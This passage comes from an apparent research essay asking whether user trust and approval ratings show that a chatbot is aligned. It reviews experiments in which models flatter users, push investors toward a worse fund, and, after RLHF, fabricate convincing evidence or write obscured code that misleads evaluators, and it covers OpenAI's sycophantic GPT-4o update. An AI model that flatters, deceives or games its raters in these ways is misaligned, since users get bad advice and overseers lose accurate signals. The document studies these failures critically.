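The clearest evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as a party to an everyday dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose four disputes in which the forum had ruled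 against the writer but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had sided with the writer. Some participants read GPT-4o's supportive reply, and others read a critical version that agreed with the forum.

In another experiment, reported in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

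Participants then rated the model from 0 to 7 on ten items from the second version of the MDMT. Four concern performance: dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. The other six make up the moral score: moral, truthful, considerate, genuine, has integrity and has goodwill. The table shows how much higher or lower participants rated the flattering model than the critical one.

| Rating | Reading one reply | Live chat | Live chat, in points |
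|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% | +0.45 |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% | +0.46 |
| Would use the model again | +13% | +13% | +0.61 |
| Conviction of having been right | +62% | +25% | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% | −0.49 |

The moral items are the closest to alignment, and the moral score rose about as much as the performance score. An analyst who looked only at moral trust would still have preferred the flattering model. Participants also described the two models as objective or fair about equally often, according to the preprint. The flattery seems to have affected what participants were willing to do. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who used the critical model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who used the flattering one.

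The flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as the 11 commercial models the researchers tested in 2025. On average, those models sided with the writer in 51% of disputes where the forum had not. All 11 are now old, so the figure may not hold for current models.

The flattering model was probably the worse one in the written disputes, since it told people they were right when most outside observers thought otherwise. The live chats are harder to judge, because nobody established who had been right in those conflicts and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. The critical model condemned everyone, including any participants who had done nothing wrong, and those people had good reason to trust it less. Neither model was aligned, because each gave the same verdict whatever the participant described.

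The experiments also had no neutral model for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the results can't show how much flattery raised scores and how much criticism lowered them. This matters for understanding users' psychology, but less for the company, because an update that replaced criticism with praise would raise its score either way.

A user can trust a chatbot more for agreeing with her even if she isn't vain. Suppose she is 80% sure that she behaved well, and thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be a careful adviser, which gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, or a careless one, which picks a verdict at random. She should then expect a careful adviser to side with her 74% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. If the chatbot agrees with her, she should become 60% confident that it is careful. If it disagrees, her confidence should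 fall to 34%. This reasoning follows correctly from her beliefs, but if she actually behaved badly, it will usually lead her to lose trust in a careful adviser. It also overlooks the possibility that the chatbot is a flatterer. A flatterer would agree with her every time, so if she had considered that possibility, she would have to treat agreement as slightly better evidence of flattery than of careful advice.

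A warm tone may reduce the problem. About half of the 804 people read replies in a warm, casual style, which had no significant effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to make amends. But flattery raised moral trust by roughly 0.6 points less when the reply was warm, perhaps because warmth also made the criticism seem kinder. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that almost reaches zero.

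In the remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Flattery again raised both kinds of trust, by 0.68 points each. The label had a larger effect on moral trust, which was 1.09 points higher when people thought a person had written the same reply. But the label did not significantly change how far flattery shifted people's judgement of the dispute.

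### Conversational and humanlike chatbots

A chatbot's conversational style can raise trust even in obvious falsehoods. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested 477 people with an assistant that gave false information in either a more or a less conversational way. Participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant, and each sent it one question from a list (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who received the more conversational version found the information more credible.

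Liao and Sundar attribute this to a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Conversation made people less likely to apply the rule, and their trust rose. A conversational style has no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer, though it may be a reasonable basis for updating one's opinion of a machine's social skills. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the style also raises trust in true answers. It seems likely that it does, in which case the style raises trust scores regardless of the system's accuracy.

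The experiment also tested ways of encouraging people to check the answers. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, some could choose whether to click, and the rest had neither the icon nor the button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked, and trust fell only among people who clicked. People who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, but the result fits the idea that trust responds to accuracy when people see evidence about it.

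*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment that varied both warmth and correctness. In it, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot, which gave each person three correct and three wrong answers. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. They still agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Whether they checked an answer depended mostly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. This finding concerns reliance, not stated trust, but the paper also describes a 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse.

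A much larger experiment found that humanlike design doesn't always have this effect. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each person chatted with GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied the chatbot's design, including whether it had a human name, used emojis and replied at an uneven pace. They also varied its sociability, including how much empathy it expressed and whether it asked friendly follow-up questions.

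The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and with a trust game played for real incentives. In the game, players chose how many points, up to 100, to entrust to the chatbot, which might or might not return a fair share of the proceeds. People rated the most humanlike version as more humanlike than the least humanlike one, but entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.2 or more. Questionnaire scores for trust didn't rise significantly overall either. People sent the humanlike chatbot more messages, so it would have been a mistake to treat longer conversations as a sign of trust.

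Stated trust rose with humanlike design in Brazil, but in Japan it fell when the chatbot had the humanlike design features without the added sociability. These findings are exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. The country analysis involves 108 comparisons (three humanlike versions, six outcomes and six countries), and about five of those would look significant by chance. If the differences are real, a redesign could raise a company's average trust score in one market and lower it in another without changing the quality of the chatbot's answers.

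This experiment may have found so little because people chatting about cooking have little to lose. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that the humanlike features also did little to change how people rated the chatbot's competence or how well its values matched their own. They suggest that a human manner raises trust only when people also see competence and shared purpose. Flattery would plausibly make a chatbot seem to share someone's purpose, for example when it takes her side in a quarrel.

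### One chatbot promoting two funds

An experiment at the University of Bayreuth changed which product a chatbot promoted. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to invest part of a regular income in one of two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged 2 units of experimental currency per purchase and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and 3%. For any amount x that a person invests each period, her final payout is proportional to:

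(x − purchase charge) × (1 − final fee)

An investor who puts in 100 units gets 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 from the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 from the second, before the index's growth. That growth multiplies both amounts equally, so the second fund is better for her however the market performs. For someone who puts in 45 units, the first fund is better because it returns 39.1 and the second returns 37.8, again before growth. The researchers could therefore say which fund was right for each person without knowing that person's attitude to risk.

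A random draw decided which fund the chatbot promoted. The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, knew the fees and how much the person was investing. In other groups, the adviser was a person who earned a bonus if the investor chose a particular fund. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so after receiving advice.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
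|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Untrained person | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The study didn't use a trust scale, so it is evidence about influence rather than trust, but it did measure investors' satisfaction. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 4.08 when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. For the bank's chatbot, the figures were 3.98 and 3.76. Satisfaction therefore reflected the quality of the advice to some extent, but it stayed well above the middle of the scale even among investors who got the bad advice, about two-thirds of whom chose the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit, but say it can't establish whether the advice was bad.

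The difference in satisfaction is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks, because the chatbot had the same objective in both cases. It promoted whichever fund the draw had assigned, so satisfied customers who got good advice were rating a system that would have misled them if the draw had assigned the worse fund. The bad advice was not due to incompetence, since the model identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases when the researchers asked it to.

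### Little credit for catching mistakes

If flattery raises trust, correcting people might lower it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examined a related case, in which an AI assistant corrects a human expert. In the study, 157 participants played a student planning a semester with an academic adviser. For some, the adviser overlooked an invalid course choice. Depending on the group, the adviser caught the mistake later by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or worked with an assistant that flagged the problem automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

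Participants trusted the adviser less when the adviser made the mistake. Without AI, average trust in the adviser was 84.6 out of 100 when nothing went wrong and 63.9 when the adviser made the error. When the adviser asked the AI assistant to check, the figures were 83.3 and 67.3. Trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between cases where it caught a real error and cases where it found nothing to correct.

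In this study, good conduct did not raise trust, but it did not lower it either. The evidence is fairly weak because only 109 people rated the assistant, and it was always right, so they had little basis for telling a good assistant from a bad one. Still, the result suggests that a company could add a safeguard that prevents real harm and see no increase in trust. Cheng and colleagues came closest to finding a penalty for good conduct. Their participants trusted a critical model less than a flattering one, although the critical model was criticising the participants themselves.

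### Small effects, better questions and informed users

A defender of trust scales could object that flattery's effects are small. The confidence intervals in the live-chat experiment imply gains of about 0.3 standard deviations each in performance trust and moral trust. With a gain of that size, a random user of the flattering model would give a higher score than a random user of the critical one only about 58% of the time. In the memory experiment, the gap in Jian scores between the most and least accurate aids was much larger, about 0.8 standard deviations.

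But the company is comparing averages. With 1,000 users of each version, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations is more than six times the standard error, so the average would almost certainly rise. If every misaligned system had become more flattering and nothing else had changed, trust would rise for close to 100% of them, compared with 90% in the earlier worst case. If trust still rose for 80% of aligned systems, a higher score would lower the company's confidence in alignment from 0.70 to 0.65. Relative to the length of each scale, the gain in moral trust from the live chats is about two-thirds as large as the company's rise from 4.8 to 5.4, so flattery could account for a good part of that rise.

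A more serious limitation is that the experiments measured reactions to a single session, and sometimes to a single reply. Users might tire of praise after a month, or learn from its consequences. Someone who refuses to apologise because a chatbot took her side may lose a friend and then change her mind about the chatbot, but only if she connects the two. These experiments can show that flattery and a conversational manner raise trust at first, but not how long the effect lasts.

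Better questions might help a little. The MDMT already asks about truthfulness and integrity, so adding more moral adjectives is unlikely to solve the problem, but questions about specific conduct seem more promising. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, so a questionnaire could ask whether the assistant had done so. Users could answer from the conversation without guessing at the model's character. However, participants called both models objective about equally often, which suggests that some users would still answer wrongly. Researchers could instead get direct evidence of the model's behaviour by reading the transcripts.

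How informed users respond depends largely on what they know. Flattery's effect on trust didn't vary significantly with people's demographic traits, personality or familiarity with AI. In the Bayreuth experiment, investors with the bank's chatbot knew that the bank's representative could earn a bonus from their choice, but not which fund would trigger it. Knowing this didn't significantly weaken the chatbot's influence. Skill didn't fully protect investors either. Among those who invested at least 67 units, who had higher financial literacy on average, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when either chatbot promoted the worse one.

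The Bayreuth investors learned only that someone had an interest in their decision, whereas readers of the phone-plan vignettes learned exactly what the dishonest assistant had done, and their trust in it fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues suggest in their preprint that people might similarly stop preferring flattery once they can see it, but the experiments didn't test this.

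## User approval in deployed chatbots and in training

In most of the experiments on flattery, participants attended a single session and were told that they were in a study. Many chatbots instead collect feedback during everyday use, by letting users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a reply.

A thumbs-up differs from a trust scale because it is one click by someone who chose to click, and it may express relief or amusement as easily as trust. Someone can approve of a chatbot's recipe without trusting the chatbot with her taxes. But both measures depend on what the user was able to see. If users approve of conversations that harm them because they can't recognise the harm, they probably won't report it on a trust questionnaire either. The size of an effect on thumbs-up rates is a much poorer guide to trust scores, where the effect might be larger or smaller.

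### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so they measured the potential for disempowerment, that is, whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.

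A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for distortion of beliefs, values and actions, each on a scale from none to severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. Distortion of values is severe when a user systematically hands her moral judgements to the chatbot, and distortion of actions is severe when she hands over many of her decisions. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because there are only four levels.

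Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate sample of about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The approval rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this held for all three kinds of distortion.

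The pattern changed when the transcript suggested that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below the overall rate when users had acted on distorted value judgements or carried out actions that Claude had scripted, but it stayed above that rate when they had adopted false beliefs.

This makes sense if people can report only the harm they have recognised. Someone who sends her ex-partner a message Claude wrote, and finds that he has blocked her, knows that something went wrong. But someone who now believes that her colleagues are spying on her would have to give up that belief before she could recognise the harm.

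The method partly produces this contrast, however. Expressions of regret were among the signs that a user had taken a harmful action, and someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is likely to click thumbs-down. The signs of an adopted false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which any satisfied user might make. The ratings therefore can't show what share of harmed users notice the harm. Still, users who had apparently come to believe falsehoods, some of whom had ended relationships as a result, as a group rated their conversations better than average.

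Sharma and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Users chose whether to give a rating, and may have done so mostly when a conversation was unusually good or bad. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. People who seek reassurance may give higher ratings in general. The pattern held across subjects, so it can't be explained only by people who discuss relationships giving higher ratings than people who discuss software. Differences between users within each subject could still explain it.

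A high potential for disempowerment doesn't prove that the chatbot behaved badly, either. In one invented conversation from a related test, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at 5pm asks the assistant to decide what to do next. One reply gave firm instructions, and an automated grader counted it as supporting disempowerment. Another gave much the same advice but handed the decision back to the user, and the grader counted it as avoiding disempowerment. Many people would reasonably prefer the first reply.

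Monthly approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, while the potential for disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations. One possible explanation is that Claude made fewer basic mistakes, which would both raise approval and leave personal conversations as a larger share of those that users rated. A company that reported only the approval rate would report a real improvement but omit the rise in potential disempowerment.

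Rare harms can hardly affect an approval rate. If one in 1,300 rated conversations severely distorted the user's beliefs, and all of those users clicked thumbs-down, the overall rate would fall by about 0.06 percentage points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI once released an update on much the same grounds as the invented company might, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's written principles, and please users. For this update, to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

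Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. In such trials, OpenAI compares versions on measures such as thumbs ratings and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their suspicion. It gave more weight to the users' response and launched the new version.

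The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should and had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The trial with users was a weak check on this update because OpenAI had already trained the model to please users. If people click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them, a reward based on thumbs ratings will make the model more agreeable, and the change will then look like an improvement in the trial. Yet user feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem after the launch. Some users evidently noticed it and said so once enough people had the model, even though the summary figures from the small trial had been favourable.

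OpenAI's account is limited as evidence because it is an early assessment of the company's own mistake, it gives no approval figures, and the effect of the thumbs ratings can't be separated from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and more safeguards for honesty. The later account said the company was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. The company also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, which good results in user trials would no longer outweigh.

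### How training on ratings weakens them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a chatbot's replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that this training increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies that the chatbot could already produce.

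The condition concerns the replies with the highest reward scores, so training can increase sycophancy even if raters usually dislike it. Suppose a user asks for help with a plan that rests on a false premise, and the chatbot has 100 equally likely replies. The reward model gives each reply a score of 3, 6 or 9.

| What the reply does | Replies scoring 3 | Replies scoring 6 | Replies scoring 9 | Average score |
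|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the premise | 0 | 52 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Agrees with the premise | 28 | 0 | 12 | 4.8 |

At first, the score is useful evidence, because corrections score higher on average and any reply that scores 3 is certain to be bad. A little training also helps. If the chatbot stops giving replies that score 3, the share of replies that correct the user rises from 60% to 83%.

With more training, the chatbot also drops the replies that score 6 and keeps only the 20 that score 9. Its average score is now 9, up from 5.8 before training. But 12 of the 20 replies agree with the false premise, so it corrects the user only 40% of the time, less often than before training. The score also can't be used to tell good replies from bad ones any more, because they all score 9. The same loss of information moves the likelihood ratio of a rise in trust towards 1.

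Using new raters wouldn't solve the problem, because the 12 agreeable replies survived by appealing to the people whose ratings trained the reward model, and they will probably appeal to other people for the same reasons. The company trained on thumbs-ups and surveyed its customers with a trust scale, but the difference between these measures doesn't matter much. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised both trust and the perceived quality of replies, so training that rewards approval can raise trust scores as a side effect.

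Meta has tested the effect of different amounts of this training. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a reply, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

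The version trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without them, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Average helpfulness scores fell as the weight increased, and both versions had lower safety scores than the one trained without hearts. The most visible change in the replies was a more positive and bubbly tone. Users often gave hearts when a conversation was ending warmly, and with too much of this training, the model began to sign off repeatedly with "Bye! Sending Love!"

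The reward model predicted user approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts users gave. But approval had only a limited connection with quality. For example, users rarely gave a heart to a refusal, even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using hearts only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

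### Approval without correctness

The hearts that users gave Meta's chatbot mostly reflected tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes people approve of more wrong answers, a question more directly relevant to users who can't check an answer. They trained small language models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program.

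| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for their wrong answers about the stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass the tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

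Later work has seriously weakened these influential results as evidence about normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

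They then re-ran the first of the three settings with the full stories, a newer model and a few other improvements, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but cut the stories as before, accuracy stayed close to chance. They had the computing budget to re-run only one setting, and they didn't repeat the human evaluations, so it remains unknown how much people would approve of the corrected model's mistakes.

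The two sets of results are compatible if the outcome depends on how much the source of the reward can check. When the reward model had access to the story, it could favour true answers, and training made the chatbot more accurate. Without the story, it could judge only the quality of the argument. Users who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar disease or a point of foreign law are closer to the second situation, so training on their thumbs-ups would be risky. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They agree that training on users' feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed products, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on hired annotators' judgements instead.

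### Sycophancy from other sources

Dropping human ratings from training wouldn't remove sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before preference training, a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example replies. After the imitation step, the models already showed at least 92% as much sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases (three models on each of three benchmarks), by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

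One of the largest increases came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can verify as correct. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 82% of the time before this stage and 94% of the time in its final version. Such rewards apparently don't stop a model from echoing users' opinions.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' preferences. This is a useful correction to the usual explanation, but it doesn't make approval ratings good evidence of alignment. They studied three published training recipes and didn't test what happens when a company trains on clicks from a live product, as OpenAI and Meta did. Even if a model is sycophantic before anyone rates it, users may still reward it for that.

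Developers now use much more than human ratings in training. According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still has a central role, but training often includes artificial examples that developers generate from a written specification or constitution for how the model should behave. Preference models, which predict which of several replies people would prefer, can also reflect more than whether users were pleased.

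Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from, which optimises harder for its score, did not much change the share of disempowering replies. This is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, since users approved of disempowering conversations more than average. But a model that scores well with this preference model could be just as disempowering as one that doesn't.

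A developer can keep a measure useful as a check on a model by not using it to train the model or to decide which version to release. A trust survey is a poor choice for this check if training already rewards thumbs-ups, because users base their survey answers and their thumbs-ups on the same conversations.

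## Trust over time: familiarity, repeated use and population surveys

Even if a company keeps its trust survey out of training, both its chatbot and its users change between surveys. The hypothetical rise from 4.8 to 5.4 has at least four possible causes. The chatbot may have improved. Users may have learned what it does well and stopped using it for other things. They may have got used to it, since people tend to like things more the more often they encounter them. Or users who distrusted it may have left.

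Only the first of these is evidence about the update. Learning makes users' opinions better informed, so the second score may be a better guide to the chatbot than the first, but the chatbot was just as trustworthy before they learned. A rise caused by familiarity isn't evidence about the chatbot. A rise caused by users leaving could even be a bad sign, for example if they left because they had caught the chatbot lying.

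### How departures raise an average

Suppose 60 of 100 users rate their trust at 6 and the other 40 rate it at 3, so the average is 4.8. If 20 of the low raters leave, the average rises to 5.25, although no one has changed their rating. If 25 leave, it rises to 5.4, which would account for the company's entire rise.

A quarter of users can plausibly stop using chatbots within about a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. About a year later, only 439 of them (37%) answered a second survey, and 108 of these had stopped using chatbots. A company that surveyed only its current users would have missed those 108 people. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to answer the second survey and adjusts the results to match. The correction is only as good as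 the researchers' model of why people drop out of the study.

Another check is to compare the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who dropped out. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) did this for a trial at a state transportation department and found no significant difference in initial trust. But this check would miss people who started with average trust, had a bad experience and then stopped answering.

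New users can have the opposite effect. If 50 sceptical newcomers with an average trust score of 4 join 100 users with an average of 5.4, the overall average falls to 4.9. The chatbot may therefore seem to be losing trust even though it is winning over sceptics.

Some published increases in trust have similar problems. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that people came to see AI as more reliable over three surveys, but the surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, so at least 15 people in the second had not answered the first. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that using a chatbot raised trust from 3.57 to 3.85, but the first figure is participants' trust in automation generally and the second is their trust in that chatbot. The two figures could differ even if nobody's trust had changed.

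### Repeated use of the same system

Frequent users of a chatbot tend to trust it more. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 among the rest. Frequent use may have raised their trust, but students who already trusted ChatGPT may also have used it more, and those who lost trust may have used it less. Students who felt highly familiar with language models trusted ChatGPT no more than others did, and those who said they understood how the models work trusted it slightly less.

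Researchers have to ask the same people more than once to see whether use changes opinions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind in which people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had access to earlier conversations, one had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the person and started afresh every day. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and dropout was similar for all three versions.

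Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose over the five days, at about the same rate for each version. Competence ratings rose by about 0.15 standard deviations per session, or 0.6 over the whole study, measured against the variation in a person's own ratings. People also became more willing to act on the chatbot's advice. The rise didn't depend on the chatbot remembering its users, because the version without memory showed it too. Dropouts can't explain the rise either, because Akbulut and colleagues analysed the same 992 people throughout. The remaining explanations are users' learning and familiarity, although the topic also changed each day and may have had some effect.

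Ratings of how appropriately the chatbot behaved stayed flat. Of the three questions, this one is the closest to alignment. If people had grown to like the chatbot more, all three ratings should have risen. People may have learned how to get useful advice from it without changing their view of its conduct. None of the questions asked about trust directly, but competence is a large part of what trust scales measure.

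Longer use doesn't always improve opinions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted how much it behaved like a friend by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which let them set the level precisely and keep it constant. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91%) stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between versions.

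In the first session, people rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the friendlier chatbots and rose for the colder ones. People rated the two kinds about equally helpful, and that difference didn't change significantly over the month. A company that surveyed users just after making its chatbot friendlier would therefore overestimate how much they would like it a month later.

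These results also bear on whether people tire of flattery. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at its coldest setting to 89% at its friendliest, though participants met a slightly narrower range of settings. The appeal of a friendly and probably sycophantic chatbot faded within a month but didn't disappear. The study measured liking, not trust, and the two may fade at different rates. Attachment didn't always fade with liking, as about 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder at the end of each week's conversations.

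### What changes when people learn

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 71 computer science students answered a trust questionnaire three times. They answered it before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and again after a 10-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a large program. The table shows their average agreement with each statement, from 1 to 5. The bottom row is the mean of the six statements.

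| Statement, shortened | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what it will do next because I understand it | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when unsure it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
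| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| Mean | 2.71 | 2.99 | 3.16 |

The mean score rose by 0.45, and nearly half of that came from the statement about understanding how Copilot behaves. Agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose by only 0.19. Much of the increase therefore seems to reflect what the students learned, including in the ten minutes of the lecture that covered how language models work.

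Students' trust also changed in different directions, which the averages don't show. When Shah and colleagues asked directly, 49% of students said their trust had risen during the lecture and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% reported a rise and 37% a fall. Students whose trust rose often cited correct code, while those whose trust fell often cited incorrect code or the need for a competent programmer to finish the work. These sensible reasons suggest that experience with checkable work makes trust better informed, but not necessarily higher.

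Trust can change even faster than this. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale. At that rate, a rise as large as the company's would take about six turns. Most of the increases came from people who started with low trust. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because people whose first rating is unusually low partly by chance tend to give a higher one next time.

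Over longer periods, trust can appear to rise or fall depending on when the surveys take place. *From “usefulness” to “dependence”* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 524 Chinese students every six months from June 2024 to December 2025. Their average trust in language models, out of 7, was 4.38, then 3.96, 3.92 and 4.49. The first two surveys alone would show a fall of 0.42, and the last two alone a rise of 0.57. As trust rose between the last two surveys, the students' ethical concerns about AI in education, including bias, opacity and dependency, also rose from 4.18 to 5.28.

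The study has serious weaknesses. Zhang reports that every student completed all four surveys, which would be extremely unusual over 18 months. The students were a convenience sample, 81% of them women and nearly all in the humanities and social sciences. The questions were also about language models in general, which changed a lot in that time, so we can't tell from the figures whether the rise came from changes in the students or in the models.

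### Use and trust in the wider population

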